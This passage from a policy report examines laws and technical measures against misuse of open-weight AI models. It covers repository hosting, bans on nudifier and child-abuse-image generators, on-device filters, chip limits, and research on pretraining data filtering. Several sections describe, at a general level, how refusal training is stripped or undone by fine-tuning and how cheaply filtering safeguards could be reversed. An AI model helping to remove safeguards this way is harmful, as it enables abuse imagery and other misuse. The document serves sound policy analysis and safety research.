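Researchers and security staff worry that hosts would remove tools they need. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the programmer who automated the removal of refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same investigation. No usage figures support or contradict this. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate security flaws but is uneasy about giving them to everybody. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

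Hosts could meet part of this concern by restricting downloads instead of removing models. Hugging Face already has a way to do this. The remaining GLM-5.3 model from the account it acted against in October requires users to accept conditions before downloading the files. Anyone can accept the conditions, but a host could also ask for a university or company affiliation at that step. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers would find this harder to provide, and any approved user could still share the files.

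GitHub's policy is a more permissive precedent. It prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm, but exempts material that also had a legitimate purpose before the abuse occurred. This protects people who publish attack code so that others can study it. The same exemption would protect nearly every safety-stripped model, because a general-purpose model almost always has some legitimate use. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He said he favoured something between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits, so that people could customise a model without removing every safeguard.

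Others object to giving private companies this much power over what people may publish. Hugging Face reserves the right to restrict material outside its listed categories as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas points out in a machine-written commentary that the clause gives no criteria for such decisions. In another commentary, it notes that a complaint mechanism exists, but that the policy sets no deadline for answering complaints and no notice period for suspending an account, even though a suspended developer could lose access to everything they host there.

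Supporters can reply that Hugging Face already makes these decisions, and that a law could require it to publish its criteria, give reasons and hear appeals. This reply works only if the law includes those protections. A host that faces a A$49.5 million penalty for leaving up a harmful model, but no penalty for removing a harmless one, will tend to remove too many models. Exempting decisions made in good faith after a proper test would reduce that pressure, as would a right to have a wrongly removed model restored quickly.

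Finally, a host can move abroad, or users can turn to one that is already there. No single country can prevent this, and a determined group will find a foreign site. But a host that moves could lose customers. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and few of them would want to follow it to a country chosen for its weak laws. Hosts that remain can still reduce casual access, and countries can block foreign services or put pressure on the app stores and payment companies they depend on. The hardest case is an inference provider that runs a large safety-stripped model from a country that refuses to cooperate. Its customers don't need expensive hardware, and their internet provider may be the only company that their own country's regulator can reach.

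## The case for outlawing purpose-built abuse tools

Duties on hosts are hard to write for general-purpose models because nearly every such model has lawful users. A narrower proposal leaves those models alone and bans tools made or adapted for a single kind of abuse. Lawmakers have aimed it mainly at software that generates sexual abuse images of children and at "nudifiers", which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude or a sexual video.

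A ban on purpose-built abuse tools is easier to win support for than limits on release, because it would inconvenience few honest users and the tools already do what the law forbids, so nobody has to forecast how dangerous they might become. The EU adopted its ban in July 2026 as part of a law that otherwise mostly postponed or lightened its AI rules. Tech Policy Press describes the European Parliament and national governments uniting behind the ban against a "rising tide of deregulation". They were responding to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced nude images of real people without their consent. Grok is a general-purpose product, however, so the case that prompted the ban did not involve a purpose-built tool.

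### Why this harm differs

Software fixes, DNA screening and bank checks can prevent harm after a model answers, because someone still has to act on the answer. A person who gets an answer about malware, for example, must also get past the target's defences. A fake nude of a real person does harm without any further step, which leaves hardly any opportunity for such safeguards to work.

Children are often harmed before an AI image is generated. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders train ordinary models on large collections of abuse photographs, or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the resulting models to other offenders. They also use the generated images to groom and blackmail children. More fakes may make it harder for police to identify real victims, and some offenders caught with genuine recordings now claim that AI made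 them.

Whether a fake nude of an adult does harm if nobody else ever sees it is more debatable, since it could be compared to a private drawing. But the person pictured can't know whether it will stay private, and its maker can send it to a whole school in seconds. The UK has made it an offence to create such an image without consent. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

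Much synthetic child abuse imagery is produced where no company can monitor it. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to Casper and colleagues. A small add-on file can adapt such a model to depict a specific child from a handful of photographs. The UK factsheet mentions an anonymous web page that linked to models of 128 named victims.

### What the figures count

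The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, publishes the most widely quoted figures. In 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). That was 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of them fell into the most severe category in UK law. Girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal AI images.

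The rise in videos works out at 26,385%, which Euronews (2026) wrongly presented as the growth in all AI-generated child abuse imagery since 2024. If the total of 8,029 includes the videos, as the charity's wording suggests, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have come across different collections.

The IWF's count includes only the material it finds. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), its analysts label a file as AI-generated based on signs such as obvious mistakes. They often recognise a fake only because they already know the victim it depicts. A convincing fake of a child they don't know could therefore be recorded as a photograph, making the count too low. The count is also a poor guide to the number of children involved because some creators produce large sets depicting the same child,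 a limitation the IWF acknowledges in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

Few reports of child sexual abuse imagery involve AI material, but the number is growing fast. The Internet Watch Foundation received 491 reports containing realistic AI abuse images in 2025, up from 193, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about one in 635 involved such images.

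Other bodies count different things. NCMEC, the American clearing house, received more than a million "AI-related" reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for training models, so the total is a poor guide to what people generate. British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 they made 420 reports of images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software rather than AI.

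Figures for adults are patchier. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and classed 50 of them, 46 of whom are women, as affected by deepfake pornography. That category is broader than it sounds. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found a page that set the member's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. Such a page invites visitors to make an image, and it can exist before anyone has made one.

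### What each law reaches

A law can ban making, possessing, supplying or using a tool, or ban only sharing the images the tool produces. The choice matters most for people who run a tool at home, because a ban on supply does not cover copies they already have.

| Law | Status | Making the tool | Possessing it | Supplying it | Using it | Sharing the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse image generators | Not in force in late July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Older law bans making the images | Older law |
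| UK, undressing tools | In force since 29 June 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Separate offence since February 2026 | Separate offence |
| EU, AI Act bans | Apply since 2 December 2026 | Only once the maker markets it or puts it into service | No | Yes | Yes, but probably not private use | Other law |
| US, Take It Down Act | Crime since May 2025, platform duties since May 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes, and threats to share |
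| Tennessee, child abuse image software | In force since July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other law | Other law |
| Australia, federal deepfake offence | In force since September 2024 | No | No | No | Only adds to the penalty for sharing | Yes |

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is among the broadest such laws. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering anything made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. "Anything" includes electronic information, so a file of model weights counts. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the file was. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions came into force that June, and section 72 was not one of them.

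Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans undressing tools. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a tool for creating fake intimate images, and carries up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that is what the tool is for, so a seller gains little by calling it a photo editor. The offence does not cover possession. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) points out that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. They also apply to British people and companies that act abroad. An internet company that unknowingly stores such a tool for a user commits no crime if it removes the tool promptly on learning what it is, which gives model repositories a strong reason to act on complaints.

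The EU instead amended the AI Act, which regulates products. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the law if the system is intended to produce that output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Penalties reach €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

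The ban on use has a large gap because it applies only to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home therefore probably doesn't break it. His conduct is left to national criminal law. The EU directive on violence against women, which member states must put into effect by June 2027, requires them to punish him only if he makes the image public.

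There may be another gap for downloaded models. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds an interface or other software. On that reading, a bare file of weights on a repository could fall outside the ban while an app built on it falls inside. The Next Web notes that, in practice, banning one app on Hugging Face leaves the underlying model available for the next. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as the sites that direct people to undressing tools.

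American federal law mainly targets images. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, but it doesn't prohibit selling an undressing tool. Some states also target the tools and the companies that support them. Tennessee made it a felony to possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI child abuse images. A California law that took effect in January 2026 lets victims and public prosecutors sue companies that knowingly help undressing services operate. A supplier risks liability if it continues to help for 30 days after receiving evidence.

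Australia's federal offence also targets sharing, although some states, including Victoria and New South Wales, punish making the image too. eSafety has achieved more by using its powers over services. For example, a British company withdrew three undressing sites after eSafety warned it. In September 2025 the government promised legislation to restrict access to undressing tools and make technology platforms responsible for blocking them.

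### Hard cases

A ban on purpose-built tools requires a way to determine what a tool is for. This is easy when the seller's website offers a menu of sex acts, but much harder in the following cases.

The UK government says its child abuse offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording supports this, because the developer of an ordinary image model did not make it for creating abuse images. The offence does cover a person who makes a small add-on to adapt the model for that purpose, because the add-on is itself a "thing" within its terms. But if the add-on reproduces a real child's face and its maker trained it on family photographs, it could also have an innocent use, such as illustrating a birthday card. A court would have to infer the purpose from other evidence, such as how the maker advertised the add-on or what images were on the same computer.

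Under EU law, the original developer's position depends on whether fitting an add-on counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the developer is not responsible. If it doesn't, abuse becomes a foreseeable result of publishing almost any capable image model, and the developer has to show that its safeguards were reasonable. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* collects the legislators' stated reasons. Under these, the corrections expected of a developer after users get round its safeguards depend on how it released the system, and open-source releases are named specifically. A developer that can't recall its weights is therefore not expected to do so. The harder question of what it should have done before release remains open, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

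A program that recognises abuse images doesn't create any, so neither law bans it as a generator, but the material used to train it is illegal to possess without authority. Researchers might also need a generator, either to produce test images for the detector or to find out whether a new model can make them. In the UK, possessing one would be a crime unless they could prove that they were preventing, detecting or investigating crime. That defence might cover a university team, but few people would want to risk a five-year sentence by testing it in court. The Act therefore lets a minister authorise organisations to hold such tools for testing. The EU exempts legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, where national law recognises the defence.

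A tool that generates sexual images can have lawful users as well as abusive ones. Adults may want sexual images of themselves, and performers may sell them. EU law permits this with the consent of the person depicted, and its recitals also allow for clothes-fitting apps and medical simulations. Under UK law, by contrast, supplying a tool for making fake intimate images is illegal unless the supplier proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using it without consent.

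Both approaches depend on checking consent, which sites now do poorly. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the biggest undressing sites mainly ask users to tick a box saying they have permission. To avoid exposing a real person, testers uploaded a photorealistic picture of someone who does not exist to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The test suggests that the sites check very little, though it does not prove that they broke the law, because an invented person cannot refuse consent. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process photographs or to have legal protection to test them with pictures donated by real people.

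A law that strictly tested a tool's purpose would not have covered Grok. Few would call Grok an undressing tool, yet PBS reported that people consistently used it to make intimate images of adults and minors. The EU's ban would cover it because the EU tests a tool's safeguards, and the ban also covers a general image model that somebody releases with its safeguards removed. The EU ban is therefore broader than a ban on purpose-built tools, which it is often taken to be, and people who publish unrestricted image models have reason to worry about it. Many people in Britain want something even broader. In a poll for the IWF, 82% of adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

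### Enforcement through ordinary companies

Most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore, according to Shultz and colleagues. A fine of €35 million does little to deter operators nobody can identify. Enforcers have had more success acting against the companies that supply those operators with customers and services.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites. By June 2025, ten sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running them. The same month, Meta sued a Hong Kong company that kept advertising undressing apps on Meta's platforms after Meta removed earlier ads. Such advertisers replace blocked web addresses with new ones. In December 2026, Mantzarlis again found ads on Meta, this time for the platform behind one of the leading sites.

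App stores can remove a listing in minutes, and Apple and Google already have rules against sexual content. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the stores are often the main route to these apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google (for both its app store and its search engine) and Meta how they assess and reduce the risk. These requests for information do not establish wrongdoing. Removing an app leaves the operator's website working. Google promised in 2024 to remove undressing sites from search results or rank them lower, but The Fuller Project, citing research by a Danish organisation, reported that Google had failed to do so and that search engines were largely responsible for the sites' growth.

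Late in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that five of the ten leading sites used the internet company Cloudflare and six let people sign in with a Google account. One was paying X for a verification badge. A year later the leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google. At least two sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Alibaba's Qwen. If the label is accurate, Alibaba could do little about it unless the sites used its servers, but whoever runs the model for them could cut them off.

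Payment companies have particular power because most undressing sites exist to make money. In August 2025, the attorneys general of 47 American states and territories asked them to stop serving sellers of deepfake sexual images. Such pressure can work quickly, but people can also get around it quickly. In May 2025, a large site for sharing image models banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where no card payment was involved.

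### Did people stop using them?

The clearest evidence of displacement still comes from the three sites withdrawn from Australia. One competitor's growth could account for at most two-fifths of the traffic they lost, but the comparison doesn't include any other sites that gained traffic.

Worldwide, the ten most-visited undressing sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, about 6.3 million of them from the EU, according to estimates Mantzarlis took from the web-traffic company Similarweb. One regular user can account for many visits, and the list of leading sites changes as some close and others grow. Still, a large market plainly remains after two years of lawsuits and advertising bans. On the morning the EU ban began, nine of the ten sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy. It is too soon to judge the law from one morning, but regulators can compare later traffic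 with the October figures.

Search results for a domain can remain after authorities seize it. For 26 of the members of the European Parliament in their audit, Shultz and colleagues found search records that pointed to domains already removed, in some cases because the authorities had seized them. The researchers want search engines to delete every result for a seized domain automatically. This would cost little and spare victims from requesting removal one page at a time.

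Pressure on companies does not stop someone from running a modified image model on a home computer. A possession offence lets police charge that person over the tool itself, even if they find no finished images, but they still have to find the tool. The UK's new Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock a phone or laptop if the officers reasonably suspect it holds child abuse images. A scan takes about 15 seconds but only recognises images already in a police database, so it would miss both the generator and any new images made with it.

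## The case for controls on the user's device

When a model runs on a user's own device, no company receives the request, so a technical control has to act on the device itself. British ministers, child-safety charities and several American states are now building or demanding such controls. Most of them mainly want to stop grooming, keep children away from pornography and prevent them from sharing nude images, rather than to restrict AI tools, but the same controls can limit what people do with an AI tool, whoever made it.

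Schools and employers can restrict which programs a computer will run. A parent can restrict a child's account, and the operating system can pass the child's age to apps. Software on a phone can examine images before displaying them. In principle, a chip could also block some kinds of computing.

### Managed devices at school and work

An organization that lends out computers usually enrols each one with a management server first. The server sends the computer rules that the operating system enforces and the user's account cannot change. On many laptops and tablets, the rules return even after a factory reset, because the device contacts its manufacturer when it restarts and the manufacturer's records list it as the organization's.

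Most of the rules apply to programs and websites, not to what anyone types. A blocklist bans specific programs and sites, so it misses a chatbot that appeared last week. An allowlist permits only approved programs, so it stops unrestricted tools the administrator has never heard of. It also blocks a lot of harmless software, and someone has to handle requests for exceptions.

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires American schools that accept federal discounts on internet access to use filters. The law covers images, so it doesn't require schools to block a chatbot that writes malware. In Britain, Lord Tarassenko proposed a broader measure in February 2026, moving an amendment for a national register of software and websites that pupils may use for education (Parallel Parliament, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2026). Schools could have used the register as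 an allowlist.

### Parental controls and age signals

On Apple's devices, parental controls start with a child account, which is compulsory for children under 13 and available up to 18. A parent can choose the child's apps and approve each download. Apple (2026) announced in June that parents would also be able to require approval for every new website a child opens in Safari. Website approval matters because many undressing services and unrestricted chatbots are websites that require no download. Apple can also tell an app the child's age range without revealing a birthday, and children cannot change this setting without a parent's approval, according to 9to5Mac.

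California will make age signals compulsory from 1 January 2027. The latest amendments became law in September (CalMatters, 2026). When an adult sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the main user's age and place that person in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. An app has to request the bracket when somebody downloads and opens it, and its developer can no longer claim not to know that the user is a child. Penalties reach $7,500 per affected child for intentional violations.

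The signal contains only an age, so it does not show whether an app is dangerous, and developers only have to use it to comply with whatever other laws apply. It also depends on an honest answer at setup. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) notes that a child can easily lie when a website asks for a birth date. California's solution is to have a parent enter the age once, but nobody checks that the person setting up the device is a parent.

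The law also leaves other gaps for AI tools. Legislators dropped a plan to extend the signals to browsers and websites, so an undressing site with no app won't receive one. They also exempted operating systems that anyone may copy, modify and redistribute. According to CyberInsider (2026), this exemption appears to cover the main versions of Linux, which is popular with people who run models at home. A program for running models probably counts as an application under the law, but a file of model weights on its own probably doesn't.

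Texas requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, finding that it probably violated free speech, but an appeals court let it take effect in May 2026 (FPF, *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court declined to intervene (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026), and the case continues. Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed similar laws, and Alabama's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts*, 2026).

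The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, considers California's original law unconstitutional (EFF, 2026). It expects the penalties to push companies into checking identity documents or faces, though the law requires only a stated age. EFF dropped its opposition to the amendments once they exempted open-source systems and left out websites.

### Detecting images on the device

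Software can recognize a forbidden image by comparing its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, or by using a classifier, a small AI model trained to recognize nudity or abuse in pictures it has never seen. Only a classifier can catch newly generated images.

Apple's Communication Safety feature uses the second method. It blurs nudity in messages and video calls and is on by default for users under 18. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, published in June 2026, criticised the feature for not covering the camera, search or other companies' messaging services. Apple says some third-party apps now use it. The government gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images across the whole device.

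The companies made changes, but ministers judged the changes inadequate. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 September that she would bring in a law "as soon as we can", but gave no date. She said she would reconsider if the companies acted first. Under the principles in DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the block would cover the camera and every app and be on by default. Only an adult who passed an age check could lift it.

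A filter on the device that blocks nude images would be useful against undressing tools because it examines the picture itself, whatever its source. A boy who made a fake nude of a classmate could not view the result on his phone, whether he used an app, a foreign website or a model on the phone itself. But the filter would not detect instructions from a text model for breaking into a network.

Some British politicians want filters for adults too. In March 2026 Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, proposed that every smartphone and tablet supplied in the UK should have "tamper-proof" software to stop people from recording, sending or viewing child abuse images, including realistic computer-generated ones. The proposal did not cover personal computers, though ministers could have added them later (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Nash withdrew it after the government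 promised more work on the technology. By November, he and the Labour MP Jess Phillips were leading a campaign to add the filters to existing devices too, through a compulsory update (Bergmann, *Großbritannien*, 2026).

### Limits built into chips

A chip running an AI model does much the same multiplication and addition whether the model is writing ransomware or a recipe, so it can't detect a harmful request from the calculation. But it could limit its speed, report its location, stop working unless somebody renews a licence, or run only software with an approved digital signature.

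Most proposals for building controls into hardware concern the expensive chips in data centres. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) suggested such controls partly to help enforce export restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed location checks for the same purpose. A location check could show that somebody had smuggled a chip abroad, but it would not stop someone from running a model with its safeguards removed on a gaming computer at home.

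The one well-known precedent on personal hardware dates from 2021, when Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected a common form of cryptocurrency mining and halved its speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by mid-2022 outsiders had defeated the limit altogether. Mining was also easier to detect than harmful AI use, because it repeats a distinctive calculation over and over.

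Requiring chips to run only models with an approved signature would be more effective, because they would block modified models. Game consoles already restrict software in this way. But somebody would have to approve every model, including those that researchers and hobbyists adapt for themselves, and the requirement would not affect the millions of chips already in use. No country appears to require anything like this for personal computers.

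### Who administers the device

All of these controls depend on someone other than the user having the final say over the device's software. Otherwise, the user could turn them off.

| Device | Who has the final say | What a control can do |
|---|---|---|
| School laptop | The school | Block unapproved programs and websites |
| Teenager's phone | A parent, within limits set by the manufacturer | Block apps, websites and nude images, if the recorded age is right |
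| Adult's own computer | The adult | Filter or warn, for as long as the adult wants it to |
| Criminal's offline machine | The criminal | Almost nothing, unless the chip has a limit the criminal can't remove |

Controls are easiest to apply on a school laptop, but they cover only that laptop, and a pupil who wants an unrestricted chatbot can use a computer at home. Controls on a teenager's phone are less reliable than they seem, because a parent may never have set up the child's account, or may have entered a false age to settle a dispute over an app.

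The owner of an ordinary computer can usually replace any of its software, including the operating system. On an iPhone, Apple decides what the system contains, and the owner cannot remove a part that Apple wants to keep. Nash's proposal relies on this control by treating the manufacturer as the administrator of every adult's phone, so it could work on phones but would be much harder to apply to computers. People who generate abuse images with open-weight models mostly need a computer with a good graphics card, so the filter would miss the computer where they make the images and catch only the images they moved to a phone.

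Courts sometimes order supervision of an adult's computer. In Britain and the United States, a judge can require a convicted sex offender to accept monitoring software and inspections. This limits the control to people with a known history, but it comes only after a conviction.

Even a compulsory update cannot reach the offline machine of a criminal, who never has to connect it to the internet. The criminal can also keep an old computer or install a system without the filter.

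### The privacy objection to scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known abuse images during upload to its iCloud storage service. If an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would review them and could report the user. Two months later, a group of leading computer-security researchers published the standard case against the idea in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

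They argued that scanning on the device can extend a search from what people have sent to a company's servers to everything they keep on their phones. The owner can't tell what the scanner is looking for, and a government that wanted to find political leaflets would need only to change the list of material to search for. The scanner also gives hackers something new to attack. Because the software is on every phone, offenders can study it and learn to alter images so that it misses them, and malicious people can make innocent images that set it off. Outsiders had extracted Apple's matching program and produced false matches within weeks of the announcement.

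Apple had tried to answer the point about governments by using only fingerprints that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied. Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior British intelligence officials, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that careful design could make scanning safe in many situations. But comparing lists works only for known images. Detecting AI-generated images requires a classifier, which has no list to compare, so outsiders would find it harder to establish what it blocks.

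Apple abandoned its plan in late 2022. The British proposals differ in that their filters would block an image without telling anyone. Nash's amendment would have barred the software from sending data off the device or identifying its user. This answers much of the objection about surveillance, because a mistake would block a picture but not lead to a police visit. It doesn't settle what a later government might require once the software is on every phone. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London calls scanning on the device "the least evil approach" but warns that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages, according to The Next Web's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026). The worry has some basis in Britain, where Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new customers in early 2025 rather than build a back door, as Bergmann recalls.

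A filter's mistakes matter even if nobody reports them. Nash told the Lords that the hard part was getting false positives below 1%. If that means 1% of innocent images, a person who sees 500 pictures a day could lose up to five. Apple and Google have warned ministers about holiday photos and pictures sent to a doctor. Adults could turn off the government's nudity filter by passing an age check, which the privacy group Big Brother Watch opposes as a digital ID check. Nobody could turn off Nash's filter, so a parent might have no remedy if it blocked a photo of their toddler in the bath.

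### Evidence that the controls reduce harm

There is little evidence about AI tools, so the most relevant research concerns older household internet filters. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, analysed surveys of thousands of European children and then tested the result on about 1,000 in Britain. Filters made hardly any difference to whether a child had seen sexual material. By their estimate, between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to protect one child. But these were mostly web filters, which are easier to avoid than a block covering the camera and every app.

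Claims that the newer technology works come largely from people with a stake in it. SafeToNet, the British company that sells HarmBlock, says the software has proved that a phone can stop children from seeing or filming explicit content. The National Crime Agency says only that device restrictions "have the potential" to prevent serious abuse.

Britain may soon provide better evidence. Apple introduced age checks there in 2026 and turned on its protections for iPhone users it had not verified as adults. DCMS reports that the IWF and Childline's reporting service for children received 394 reports involving sexual blackmail in 2025, up from 19 in 2022, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That rise is weak evidence against Apple's protections, because they were new and did not cover Android phones or most apps, and because more children may have learned of the service. Comparing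 iPhone and Android users over a longer period would be more informative, particularly if the service also recorded which images an AI tool had made.

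## Can safeguards be built to survive modification?

If developers could build safeguards that survived modification, they could publish a model's weights with much less risk, and the dispute over open release would matter less. Researchers have made real progress since 2025, but mostly against the misuse of specialised scientific knowledge.

### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. The model is like a chemist who won't explain how to make a nerve agent but might be pressed into telling, unlike someone who never studied chemistry and has nothing to tell. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes refusal training as often no more than a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Undoing it takes little further training because the model has nothing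 new to learn.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is harder to misuse, because someone has to teach it the subject first. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge after training. They can also leave the knowledge in and train the model so that its refusals withstand later changes.

### The main test of filtering

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of data filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions filtered to keep them from learning biology related to weapons. They used fairly harmless material on such topics as a stand-in for dangerous instructions.

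The filter began with a keyword search. Any document containing fewer than two terms from a list that included words such as "pathogen" went straight into the training data. This cleared more than 91% of documents with almost no computing. A small AI classifier then screened the rest for documents to discard, using about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. In the final phase, the classifier would have readmitted nearly half of the discarded documents, which suggests that much of what the strict filter removed was harmless science. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on this experiment, also list the loss of many harmless documents as a drawback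 of the approach in their survey.

It was difficult to measure whether the filtered models lacked the removed knowledge. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology were essentially unchanged. However, those general tests left out virology because it overlaps so much with the removed material, so they could not measure what a vaccine researcher would lose.

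The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not give the models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This matters for companies that adapt a model for ordinary purposes and don't want to make it dangerous.

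In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. Each set of attempts took about 17 hours on two processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training material. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands, and they place more hope in the difficulty of getting the material. The collection they used and its related tests cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this difficulty would hold anyone back for long.

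The team also tried training models on false biology instead of only withholding knowledge from them, but this failed. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict these results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities. OpenAI had reduced the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the filtering worked. Instead, it did about as well as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering.

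The gpt-oss result is good evidence that reducing the training data on a subject does not keep a model from learning it, but much weaker evidence against thorough filtering. OpenAI had screened out some hazardous material, but had only cut several biology datasets by about half. Textbooks and papers repeat the same facts many times, so a model can learn most of them from the half that remains. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed everything their filter flagged.

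It is also a reason to be wary when a developer says it filtered its data. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for the filtering. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a release resembles the O'Brien experiment or gpt-oss.

### More precise filters

Removing a whole document from the training data because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With medical tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was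 about one-thirtieth. Knowledge of biology declined slightly, and knowledge of other subjects did not decline noticeably.

Their work also eases the worry that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. The model whose training data excluded whole medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

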